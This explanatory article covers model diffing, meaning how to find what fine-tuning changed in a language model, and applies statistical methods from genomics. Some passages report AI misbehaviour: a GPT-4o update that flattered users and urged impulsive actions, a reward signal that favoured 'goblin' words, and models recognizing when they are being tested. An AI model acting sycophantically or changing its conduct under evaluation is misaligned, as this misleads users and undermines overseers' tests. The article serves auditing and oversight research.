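# Finding what changed in a language model after fine-tuning: statistical methods for model diffing

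## What fine-tuning changes and what it means to compare two models

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a language model to find out how they differ. Usually one version is a *base model* and the other is the same model after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on new data. Developers fine-tune a model to produce particular behavior, such as polite answers or refusals of dangerous requests, and they normally check for that behavior afterward. Model diffing is mostly used to find the changes nobody intended. Researchers can look for these changes in the numbers the models compute internally or in the text they write.

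OpenAI found a fairly harmless example in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. No evaluation had detected the increase, and it did not look alarming at the time.

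A few months later, creature words became more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to favor the outputs with creature words. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion as with it. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI learned this, and its training data also contained mentions of goblins.

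### How fine-tuning works

A language model takes in text and gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a *logit*. If the logits are $z_1, z_2, \dots$, then token $i$ has probability $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The model generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. It computes the logits using billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict enormous amounts of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them further with a narrower aim.

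In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of good responses, and training makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. In preference-based training, people or another model pick the better of two replies, and developers can use those choices to build a reward signal for reinforcement learning or to adjust the model directly. Companies combine these methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning with many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result.

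This difference matters for side effects because people can read a supervised dataset before training on it, whereas in reinforcement learning nobody writes the responses in advance. A quirk of the reward can therefore favor a habit that appears in no instruction or example. Developers may then reuse the model's outputs as supervised data for the next model, which is one way the goblins could have spread.

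The changes made by fine-tuning may be few enough to find. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) argues that because fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than pretraining and has narrower targets, its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model. It also notes that worrying behaviors such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often emerge during fine-tuning, though base models probably show them too, and fine-tuning may change how often they occur and what triggers them. Much of what a diff has to find is therefore a shift in frequency, which is harder to detect than a new behavior.

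### Looking inside: activations, latents and steering

A language model processes input text through many layers to produce logits. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. In Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, an activation has 1,152 numbers. The individual numbers are rarely meaningful on their own. Many researchers assume instead that concepts correspond to *directions* in the space of activations, and that a model represents more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap.

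A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction of entry $j$, and $f_j(h)$ is how strongly that entry is active, which is zero for most entries. Each entry is called a *latent*. People or other language models try to work out what a latent stands for by reading the passages on which it is most active and naming what they have in common. They often succeed, but often there is no obvious answer.

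A simple way to compare two models with an SAE is to encode both models' activations with the same dictionary. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned separately on four tasks, and a public SAE trained on the original model. Because the dictionary stays the same, any change in the latents has to come from the model. The dictionary can show familiar concepts appearing in new places, but because it was learned from the original model, it may have no latent for a concept that fine-tuning added. Researchers built *crosscoders*, sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once, partly to address this limitation.

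Even a well-chosen name for a latent describes only what its activity correlates with, so a latent that is active on flattering text may not cause the model to flatter. *Steering* tests for a causal effect by adding a vector $v$ to the activation while the model writes, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model then flatters more, the direction of $v$ has some causal influence on flattery. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, against concluding more than that, because one added vector can disturb several features at once.

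### Where model diffing came from

The term "model diffing" was in use by November 2019, when Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on the Alignment Forum (evhub, 2019). The post describes model diffing as a research direction that aims to compare models systematically in terms of high-level concepts, which might let an overseer follow how a model changes during training. Olah, then head of OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of neural networks, commented that the post's description of his views was pretty accurate.

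Model diffing is often compared to reviewing a change in software, where programmers read the "diff", a list of altered lines, and skip the rest of the program. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) suggested reviewing a model's safety in the same way, by looking at how it has changed from one already deployed. They trace the problem to the Clarity team in 2018. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Anthropic has since used model diffing for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, to track how signs that the model recognized it was being tested emerged during training.

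Comparing two models is harder than comparing two versions of a program. A software diff lists exactly the lines that changed, and a programmer can read it. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's also gives an exact diff, but the result is billions of small numbers that nobody can read. A readable diff of two models is always an interpretation, which can leave out real changes and include false ones. For this reason, Barez and colleagues advise treating features that seem to belong to only one model as hypotheses.

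One way to test whether such an interpretation is right is the "auditing game", which the 2019 post already describes. One researcher secretly modifies a network, for instance so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another has to work out the change by examining the network's internals. The language-model version uses *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to have a known property. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject, a common way to make such models, biases their activations so strongly that researchers can identify the subject from the bias. Tests on these models may therefore be easier than real cases.

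Fine-tuning can also change behaviors other than the one it was meant to change. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an automated auditor that compared Gemma 2 9B with a version trained to assume that the user is female. The auditor reported shorter answers, less formatting and missing "I am an AI" disclaimers, and the differences that the team spot-checked seemed to be real. But it never found the assumption about the user's gender, which shows that an audit can find real differences and still miss others.

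### Why benchmarks miss unexpected changes

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. It covers only what its makers thought to measure, so it can miss side effects they did not anticipate. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, each component of the update had looked beneficial when tested alone, the standard evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model. None of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good evaluation and trial results. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

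Jiralerspong and Bricken call such surprises "unknown unknowns" and suggest that model diffing could have caught this one. It might have, but OpenAI overruled a warning from its testers, partly because "slightly off" is hard to weigh against a good test score. A diff would have had to be more specific than that to change the decision.

A benchmark can cover the right topics and still miss changes in how a model answers. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, observe that many tests of behavior reduce a response to a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". Two models can agree on that token but hedge, justify or frame the answer quite differently. Free-form replies show these differences, but only on the prompts that someone thought to include. Google DeepMind's team notes the same limit in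 earlier behavioral diffing, so its auditor writes its own prompts.

### What counts as a difference

Two models can differ in their activations or latents on the same text, which is a *representational difference*, or in what they write in reply to the same prompts, which is a *behavioral difference*. Since even a single model's replies vary from one draw to the next, a behavioral comparison has to cover the whole distribution of replies. Pope and colleagues compare $p_{M_1}(y \mid c)$ with $p_{M_2}(y \mid c)$, the probabilities that the two models give to each reply $y$ in a context $c$, where a context is a group of related prompts.

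Logits sit between a model's internals and its sampled text, and they can reveal changes that sampling misses. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of some token at some point in a reply tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Someone who samples twenty replies still has about an 82% chance of never seeing the token there, but comparing the two models' logits at that point shows the change directly. *Diff Mining* (2026) builds on this, arguing that shifts in logits can reveal what fine-tuning did even on text unrelated to the target behavior.

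If two models write differently under the same conditions, something in their computation must differ, although a given dictionary of latents may miss it. But models can also differ internally and still write the same way. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "confessing previous faults" that shows up only in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model may not use this latent, and the base model might still be steered into confessing even though the latent seems absent from it.

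Detecting a change is also different from describing it. Fine-tuning alters the weights, so with enough data a test will nearly always find some difference between the two models. A description such as "The new model brings up goblins, mostly in its Nerdy personality" is more useful, but it can be wrong. The testers of GPT-4o had detected a change but could not describe it. OpenAI could count uses of "goblin" in November only because a person had already noticed the word, and finding the cause took a separate investigation months later.

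### This pair of models, or the recipe in general

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model once and the result seems ruder. It might want to know whether this particular model is ruder than its predecessor (the pair question), or whether the training recipe, meaning the data, settings and procedure, tends to make models ruder (the recipe question). The two questions need different evidence.

The reason is that training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, affects things such as the order of the training examples, so running one recipe twice with different seeds gives two different models. Write $d(s)$ for the measured difference between the base model and the model trained with seed $s$. The pair question is about $d(s)$ for the one seed that the company ran, and the company can estimate that number as precisely as it likes by collecting more prompts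 and replies. The recipe question is about the average of $d(s)$ over all the seeds the company might have run. Testing a single model, even on a million prompts, reveals almost nothing about how much $d(s)$ varies between seeds.

Models fine-tuned with the same recipe can vary a lot when only the random seed differs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five fine-tuned models for each combination of base model and dataset, identical except for the seed, and scores their harmfulness on a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially for every combination, so that increase looks like a property of the recipes, while the score of 0.82 is specific to one model. If someone compared two recipes with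 one run each and found a gap of 0.09, the seed alone could have produced it.

Some properties of a fine-tuned model hardly change with the random seed, while others vary widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of replies without an answer line in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. A single run would not have shown which result was stable. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) had already recommended comparing training procedures by their average over seeds, but large models are expensive to train and many comparisons still rest on one run. One run is enough for a company deciding whether to release the model it has, but not to support a general claim such as "preference training makes models sycophantic".

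### The comparison with genomics

Biologists have worked on a similar problem for decades. To learn how a disease affects a tissue, they measure the activity of about twenty thousand genes in sick and healthy samples and look for the genes that differ, a method called *differential expression analysis*. In model diffing, latents or behaviors take the place of genes, and the fine-tuned and base models take the place of sick and healthy tissue. The number of measurements can be even larger in model diffing. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a dictionary of one million features and found between four and five thousand that seemed specific to each model, most of them not immediately interpretable. With so many measurements, some differences will appear by chance. Testing twenty thousand unaffected genes at the usual 5% threshold would flag about a thousand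 as changed. Biologists therefore limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported differences that are false, and require *replicates*, independent repetitions such as separate patients. The analogy is imperfect because biologists start with a fixed list of genes. Latents come from training a dictionary, and a second training run can produce a different set, while behaviors have no predefined list.

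## Normalization, variance and false discoveries: the method from genomics

A differential expression analysis begins with a table of counts. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, a sequencing machine reads millions of short RNA fragments, and software matches each fragment (a *read*) to the gene it came from. Each row of the table is a gene, each column is a sample, such as tissue from one patient, and the entry $K_{ij}$ is the number of reads from gene $i$ in sample $j$. Analysts rescale the columns to make them comparable, estimate how much each gene varies among samples from the same condition, and test every gene for a difference between conditions. They then cut the list of genes to limit the share of false positives. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* (Love, Huber and Anders, 2014) describes one of the two most popular programs for this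 work; the other is edgeR.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, build a similar table for text, with latents as rows and documents as columns. They pass each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest activation of each of 65,536 latents over the document's tokens. To compare two sets of documents, they calculate the share of documents in each set that activate a given latent, then subtract one share from the other. In one test, the documents were Vicuna-7B's and LLaVA-Next's replies to 1,000 chat prompts. LLaVA-Next contains a fine-tuned version of Vicuna. The top finding was that LLaVA-Next inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its replies. According to a model acting as judge, the share of replies containing such words was 8.6 percentage points higher for LLaVA-Next than for Vicuna.

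The reader model wrote none of these texts, so its latents only label the behavior in them. Comparing internal representations would require latents from the base and fine-tuned models themselves. Rows can also be behaviors that a judge scores directly, such as refusing or apologizing. The analogy is weakest for the columns, because a thousand prompts put to one fine-tuned model still test only one training run.

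### Normalization

Two samples rarely yield the same number of reads, so raw counts are not comparable. The obvious remedy is to divide each count by the sample's total. That works for two samples of the same material, but it can fail when their composition differs, because all the genes in a sample compete for the same reads. *An iteration normalization and test method for differential expression analysis* gives the expected count of gene $g$ in sample $k$ as

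$$E[Y_{gk}] = \frac{\mu_{gk} L_g}{S_k} N_k, \qquad S_k = \sum_g \mu_{gk} L_g$$

Here $\mu_{gk}$ is the gene's true activity, $L_g$ is its length, $N_k$ is the known total number of reads, and $S_k$ is the sample's total RNA output, which is not observed. If one gene becomes far more active, $S_k$ rises and the expected counts of all the other genes fall even though their activity has not changed, an effect called *composition bias*.

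A small example shows the size of the problem:

| Gene | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Change after dividing by totals | Change after median-of-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 200 | −41% | none |
| B | 200 | 400 | −41% | none |
| C | 300 | 600 | −41% | none |
| D | 50 | 1,000 | 5.9-fold rise | tenfold rise |

The totals are 650 and 2,200. Gene A's share goes from 100/650, or 15.4%, to 200/2,200, or 9.1%. This looks like a 41% fall, and B and C show the same fall. A more natural explanation is that the machine sequenced sample 2 twice as deeply, A, B and C did not change, and D rose tenfold.

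DESeq2 arrives at this reading with the *median-of-ratios* method. It takes the geometric mean of each gene's counts across the $m$ samples as a reference and divides each count by that reference. The median of these ratios within a sample is the sample's *size factor*:

$$s_j = \operatorname*{median}_i \frac{K_{ij}}{\left(\prod_{v=1}^{m} K_{iv}\right)^{1/m}}$$

Gene A's reference is $\sqrt{100 \times 200} \approx 141.4$, so its ratios are 0.707 and 1.414. B and C have the same ratios, while D's are 0.224 and 4.472. The median ratios, 0.707 and 1.414, are the size factors. Dividing by them gives A a count of 141.4 in both samples and D counts of 70.7 and 707. D could have risen a thousandfold without changing the size factors, because a median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying values are.

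The edgeR program uses the *trimmed mean of M-values*, introduced in *A scaling normalization method for differential expression analysis of RNA-seq data* (Robinson and Oshlack, 2010). An M-value is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between a gene's shares of the reads in two samples. By default, the method discards the 30% of genes with the highest M-values, the 30% with the lowest, and the 5% at each extreme of overall abundance. It then averages the remaining M-values, giving more weight to genes with more reads. In the example, A, B and C have an M-value of −0.76 and D has 2.56. Once trimming removes D, the average is −0.76, or a factor of 0.59. Multiplying sample 2's total by that factor gives an effective total of 1,300, exactly twice sample 1's. The two methods are closely related, since trimming 50% from each end leaves the median, as *In Papyro Comparison of TMM (edgeR), RLE (DESeq2),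 and MRN Normalization Methods* points out. In *Normalization of RNA-Seq data using adaptive trimmed mean with multi-reference*, Singh, Kirtipal and colleagues (2024) object that the amount of trimming is a rule of thumb and propose estimating it from the data.

Composition bias also affects real studies. Robinson and Oshlack reanalyzed a comparison of liver and kidney RNA in which a group of very active liver genes took up much of the sequencing. After dividing by totals, 77% of the genes that differed seemed more active in the kidney, compared with 53% after using the trimmed mean. The correction helped less with 545 "housekeeping" genes, which do basic work in every cell and should differ little between tissues. The number found to differ fell only from 421 to 357. The columns were repeated measurements of the same liver and kidney material, so the test could detect small differences between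 the two.

Both methods assume that most genes do not change. In Robinson and Oshlack's simulations, the trimmed mean tolerated up to about 30% of genes changing in one direction. The counts alone cannot confirm this assumption, because the table above would look the same if the machine had read both samples to the same depth, genes A, B and C had really doubled, and gene D had risen twentyfold.

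### Reply length, token count and activation size

Reply length in model diffing corresponds to sequencing depth in genomics, and fine-tuning often changes it. Suppose a latent is active on one token in a thousand, at random, in both models. It will be active somewhere in 18% of 200-token replies and 33% of 400-token replies. If we compare only whether a latent is active anywhere in a reply, nearly every rare concept will seem more common in the model that writes longer replies.

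Dividing by the number of tokens solves this but brings composition bias back. If a fine-tuned model adds a 100-token disclaimer to every 200-token reply, the per-token rate of everything else falls by a third, even though the model still writes all of it. Median-of-ratios would handle this case well as long as the disclaimer activates only a small share of the latents. Most counts would then stay the same, so both models would get the same size factor and only the disclaimer's latents would show a change.

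When both models read the same text, its length no longer differs, but the number of active latents still may. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had far fewer active latents per example than SAEs for base models. Part of that gap may come from the SAEs themselves, since the base and fine-tuned models had separate dictionaries. Some SAEs also keep a fixed number of latents active per token, so a newly active latent has to displace another, much as more sequencing reads from one gene leave fewer for the rest.

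Some latents activate much more strongly than others, which distorts any ranking by raw difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares the latents of Gemma 3 1B on prompts framed as evaluations and prompts framed as real use. One latent averaged 42.1 on the evaluation prompts and 36.1 on the real-use prompts, a difference of 17%. Another averaged 0.8 and 6.0, a sevenfold difference. Their raw differences are nearly equal, at about 6 and 5. Most of the latents with the largest raw differences responded to formatting.

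These normalization methods assume that most latents don't change during fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether that is true. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity above 0.960 (1 means the same direction), but the similarity of the latents fell as low as 0.557. A few strongly active latents could cause such a drop, so it does not show that most latents changed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that 100 latents accounted for 25% of the total change after fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset, and concludes that fine-tuning affects a limited portion of latents. But the other 75% of the change lies outside those 100. An analyst should therefore try more than one normalization and report the size factors too. If fine-tuning weakened every latent by 20%, median-of-ratios would remove the whole effect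 as a difference in depth.

A poor choice of normalization can make the later statistics unreliable. *Deviance-style normalization for jointly overdispersed counts* (2026) plants known differences in gene data and checks which normalizations let a test find them at a nominal 5% false discovery rate. Several simple formulas kept the rate at or below 5% on every dataset. Using values from scVI, a neural network that removes noise from the data, led to rates three to thirteen times the nominal one. This problem could also affect model diffing, where a trained network produces the table being tested.

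### Variance

Suppose a gene averages 100 reads in healthy people and 150 in sick people. Whether that matters depends on how much healthy people differ from one another. If the only randomness were in which fragments the machine happened to read, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the standard deviation would be 10. Real people vary more than that. DESeq2 and edgeR therefore use the *negative binomial* distribution, which has an extra parameter $\alpha_i$, the *dispersion* of gene $i$:

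$$\operatorname{Var} K_{ij} = \mu_{ij} + \alpha_i \mu_{ij}^2$$

With a mean of 100 and a dispersion of 0.1, the variance is 1,100 and the standard deviation is about 33, so a single count of 150 is no longer unusual.

Many experiments have only two or three samples per condition, too few to estimate a gene's dispersion well. If a gene's three samples happen to have similar counts, its estimated dispersion will be too low and a trivial difference will look significant. DESeq2 reduces this risk by sharing information across genes. It estimates each gene's dispersion separately, fits a curve that relates dispersion to average count, and pulls the estimates toward the curve, more strongly when there are fewer samples. It leaves an estimate unchanged if it is far above the curve, since that gene's counts may really be more variable.

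DESeq2 treats *fold changes*, the ratios between conditions, in a similar way. A gene with one read in one sample and four in another shows a fourfold rise that could easily be luck, so many genes at the top of a ranking by fold change are rarely active ones. DESeq2 assumes that the logarithms of the true fold changes form a bell curve around zero, and it shrinks each estimate toward zero, more strongly when there is less data. Love and colleagues tested this by splitting a mouse dataset into two halves. Only 21 of the 100 genes with the largest unshrunken fold changes in one half were also in the other half's top 100, compared with 81 after shrinkage. Rankings of latents have the same problem with rare latents, and shrinkage should help there too, whether or not latent counts follow a negative binomial distribution.

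The negative binomial itself is a worse fit for latents, because they tend to be active in bursts. It allows for many zeros and for variance well above the mean, both typical of sparse latents, but it can still get the shape of the distribution wrong. A latent for French text might be active on about half the tokens in French replies and on none in other replies. If replies are 200 tokens long and 2% are in French, the latent's average count is 2 per reply and its variance is 197, which corresponds to a dispersion of about 49. In the mouse data, the dispersion of well-measured genes was around 0.01. A negative binomial with the latent's mean and variance predicts that it will be active in about 9% of replies, rather than the true 2%.

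Sharing dispersion across latents is also doubtful. DESeq2 assumes that genes with similar average counts have similar dispersions, but a latent for semicolons could have the same average as the French latent and be spread evenly over all replies. Pulling both toward a common curve would make the French latent look less variable than it is. With thousands of prompts, there is little need for sharing because each latent has enough data to estimate its own dispersion. Sharing would be most useful for comparing training recipes, where a researcher might have only three runs of each.

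Activation strengths are not counts, and it is hard to say what doubling one means. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, considers them too poorly understood to use and records only whether a latent is active anywhere in a text, as a one or a zero. If a latent is active in a share $p$ of independent texts, the variance of each entry is $p(1-p)$, so no dispersion parameter is needed. However, the comparison misses changes in activation strength and, as shown above, becomes sensitive to text length.

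### When the variance model is wrong

Methods based on the negative binomial have also produced many false positives in genomics. In *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2022) applied DESeq2 and edgeR to 109 samples from melanoma patients, 51 taken before immunotherapy and 58 during it. DESeq2 found 144 genes that differed and edgeR found 319, with only 36 in common. They then shuffled the "before" and "during" labels a thousand times, so that any gene the programs found would be a false positive. DESeq2 found more genes in the shuffled data than in the real data 84.88% of the time, and edgeR 78.89%.

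The cause appeared to be outliers, single samples with counts far higher than expected under a negative binomial distribution. The false positives also looked convincing. Genes with large fold changes were more likely to be among them, and as a group they were rich in immune functions, which someone studying an immunotherapy would hope to find. The same could happen with latents, so a name that sounds relevant to the fine-tuning is weak evidence that the latent really changed.

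Li and colleagues recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for large samples. It compares only the order of the values, so an outlier has no more influence than any other high value. Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, shared the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR but disputed the recommendation. Li's team had based it on a benchmark that ran the Wilcoxon test on raw counts and the competing methods on normalized ones. When the Wilcoxon test was also run on normalized counts, it too produced too many false positives. This happened because the benchmark shuffled counts before normalizing them, so a high count could land in a sample with few reads and become enormous after rescaling. When Hejblum's team normalized first and shuffled afterward, the Wilcoxon test and several alternatives kept false positives to the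 intended rate.

Li's team replied in *Response to "Neglecting normalization impact in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulation"* (2024) that this criticism did not affect their main finding about DESeq2 and edgeR. That seems right, since the result on the melanoma data did not depend on the disputed benchmark. But both programs may still be usable on large samples if extreme values are capped before the analysis. Yang, Zhang and Chen found in *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods* (2024) that this removed many of the false positives.

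For model diffing, shuffling the labels matters more than the choice of test. Language models produce outliers too, such as a reply that repeats one phrase hundreds of times. A researcher with a reply from each model to every prompt can swap the "base" and "fine-tuned" labels at random within each pair, rerun the entire analysis, and count how many differences it reports. This null comparison doesn't assume anything about how latents are distributed. It does need enough columns, which are hard to get when each column is a training run rather than a prompt. Three runs of each recipe allow only 20 ways to assign the labels.

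### Testing thousands of latents at once

A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. A dictionary of modest size at one layer has 16,384 latents. If none of them had changed, testing each at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce about 819 false hits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a dictionary of this size at each of a model's 26 layers. Testing all 425,984 latents would produce about 21,300 false hits if none had changed.

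Such a list can be mostly false even when some concepts have really changed. Carlson gives the example of 10,000 concepts, of which 100 have really changed. Even if the test catches all 100, it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, so 495 of the 595 reported changes, or 83%, are false.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold, usually 5%, by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false hit below the original threshold. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) applies it to a model's individual neurons, comparing their activity on original and AI-written prose. With 98,304 neurons and a starting threshold of 0.001, a neuron needs a p-value below about one in a hundred million to pass. This makes false hits very unlikely, but it will miss many modest changes.

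Genomics usually relies on the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which limits the false discovery rate instead. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ with $qk/m$, where $q$ is the target rate. The procedure accepts everything up to the largest rank whose p-value is within its threshold. Suppose ten latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.030, 0.045, 0.20, 0.41, 0.62 and 0.88, and the target is 5%:

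| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | no |

The last four p-values are far above their thresholds, so four latents pass. Without correction, six would have passed, and Bonferroni, with a threshold of 0.005 for all of them, would have passed two. Benjamini-Hochberg passes every latent up to the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the third p-value had been 0.018, above its own threshold, the third latent would still have passed because the fourth p-value is below its threshold.

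The 5% is an average over many repetitions of the study, so the false share of any particular list can be higher. In a list of four, one false discovery is 25%.

Testing fewer latents makes the thresholds less strict, but the choice of which to drop must not depend on the difference under test. DESeq2 drops genes with low average counts across all samples, which is legitimate because that average ignores which condition a sample belongs to. *Beyond differential expression* (Jiang, Wang and Li, 2026) reanalyzes a study of memory in mice that broke this rule. The study tested only 56 genes, chosen because they differed between the two groups in the same data. Nearly all of their p-values were tiny, so the multiple-testing correction had almost no effect. When the reanalysis tested all 3,574 genes across individual cells, none passed. DESeq2 reported 43 genes when given one combined sample for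 each of the 11 mice, but it often reported as many or more after Jiang and colleagues shuffled the mice's labels. They also found 169 genes whose variability differed between the groups, though that test treated 70 cells from 11 mice as independent. Fine-tuning could likewise make a behavior more erratic without changing its average, and a comparison of averages would miss it.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues' method for comparing texts carries a similar risk. It ranks latents by difference, turns the top 200 into at most ten hypotheses, and has a judge check these against the replies. The judge can catch a badly named latent. But if it reads the same replies that suggested the hypothesis, a difference that arose by chance will still be there, so it would be better to test the hypothesis on replies to fresh prompts.

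With enough data, a test will flag nearly every gene, just as it will find some difference between nearly any two models. Love and colleagues attribute this to genes being so interconnected that a treatment probably affects most of them at least slightly. If we test for any difference and then discard the small ones, the false discovery rate still refers to whether there was any difference at all. DESeq2 can instead test whether a change exceeds a chosen size, such as a doubling, or whether it is smaller than a chosen size. A developer who wants to show that fine-tuning left refusals nearly unchanged needs the second test, because failing to find a difference may only mean that there was too little data.

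### Correlated latents and knockoffs

Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular technical sense. Latents may not satisfy either condition, because several can respond to variants of one concept and others may suppress each other. A variant of the procedure, from Benjamini and Yekutieli, controls the rate under any form of dependence, but it divides every threshold by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. For 16,384 latents, this makes the thresholds about ten times stricter. In the ten-latent example, only one latent would pass. Correlation also makes the number of flagged latents hard to interpret, since thirty changed latents may reflect a single change in the model.

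Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tries a method designed for correlated variables. It creates a fake partner, or *knockoff*, for each latent. The knockoffs have the same pattern of correlations as the real latents but carry no extra information about the outcome. A regression then predicts the outcome from the real latents and the knockoffs together, and each latent gets a score

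$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights of the latent and its knockoff. If a latent is irrelevant, its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of those above $t$ are flukes, and the method picks the lowest $t$ at which the estimated share of flukes, with one added to the count for safety, is no more than the target.

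The outcome in this experiment was whether a movie-review sentence was positive or negative. Enkhbayar recorded the latents at one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, on 4,096 sentences and kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of those 512. Filtering by activity does not bias the result because it ignores the labels, but it excludes the rare latents that often matter most in a diff.

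The method cannot support Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the 512 latents are noise or spurious for this task, because it limits false discoveries but doesn't measure how many relevant latents it misses. It also tests whether a latent adds information beyond the others, so one of two near-duplicates may fail even though both track sentiment. The guarantee on false discoveries is also doubtful, because it requires knockoffs that match the real latents' joint distribution. Enkhbayar draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for a latent that is exactly zero on 95% of inputs. A researcher could adapt the method to model diffing by changing the outcome from "positive or negative" to "base or fine-tuned", but the experiment looked at only one model.

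### From a reliable difference to a cause

Suppose all of this goes well and a researcher has a list of latents that truly differ. The next step is often to steer with them or switch them off, on the assumption that the strongest differences matter most. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this does not follow. They define the effect of an intervention as

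$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the edit to it, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the activation. Correlations, rank tests and lists filtered by Benjamini-Hochberg all depend only on activations and outputs that occur naturally, and these generally do not determine $\alpha$. One of the paper's examples shows why. Imagine two numbers inside a model that are always equal, with an output that depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone does nothing.

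The paper tests this on four models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. In one test, Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the latent ranked first by a statistical importance score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across the models, when switching off a latent had an effect, predictions from the gradient got the direction right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear regression.

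The second range makes the regression look worse than it is. The paper counts a prediction of zero as wrong, and the regression used only the last token, so it predicted zero for any latent active only earlier in the text. The gradient also has limits. It describes the effect of small edits, and it became unreliable for most latents under very strong steering. Still, sets of latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or rank tests, in every combination of model and task. So even for a list with a low false discovery rate, evidence of a cause has to come from steering, or at least from computing the gradient.

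### How much of the method is in use

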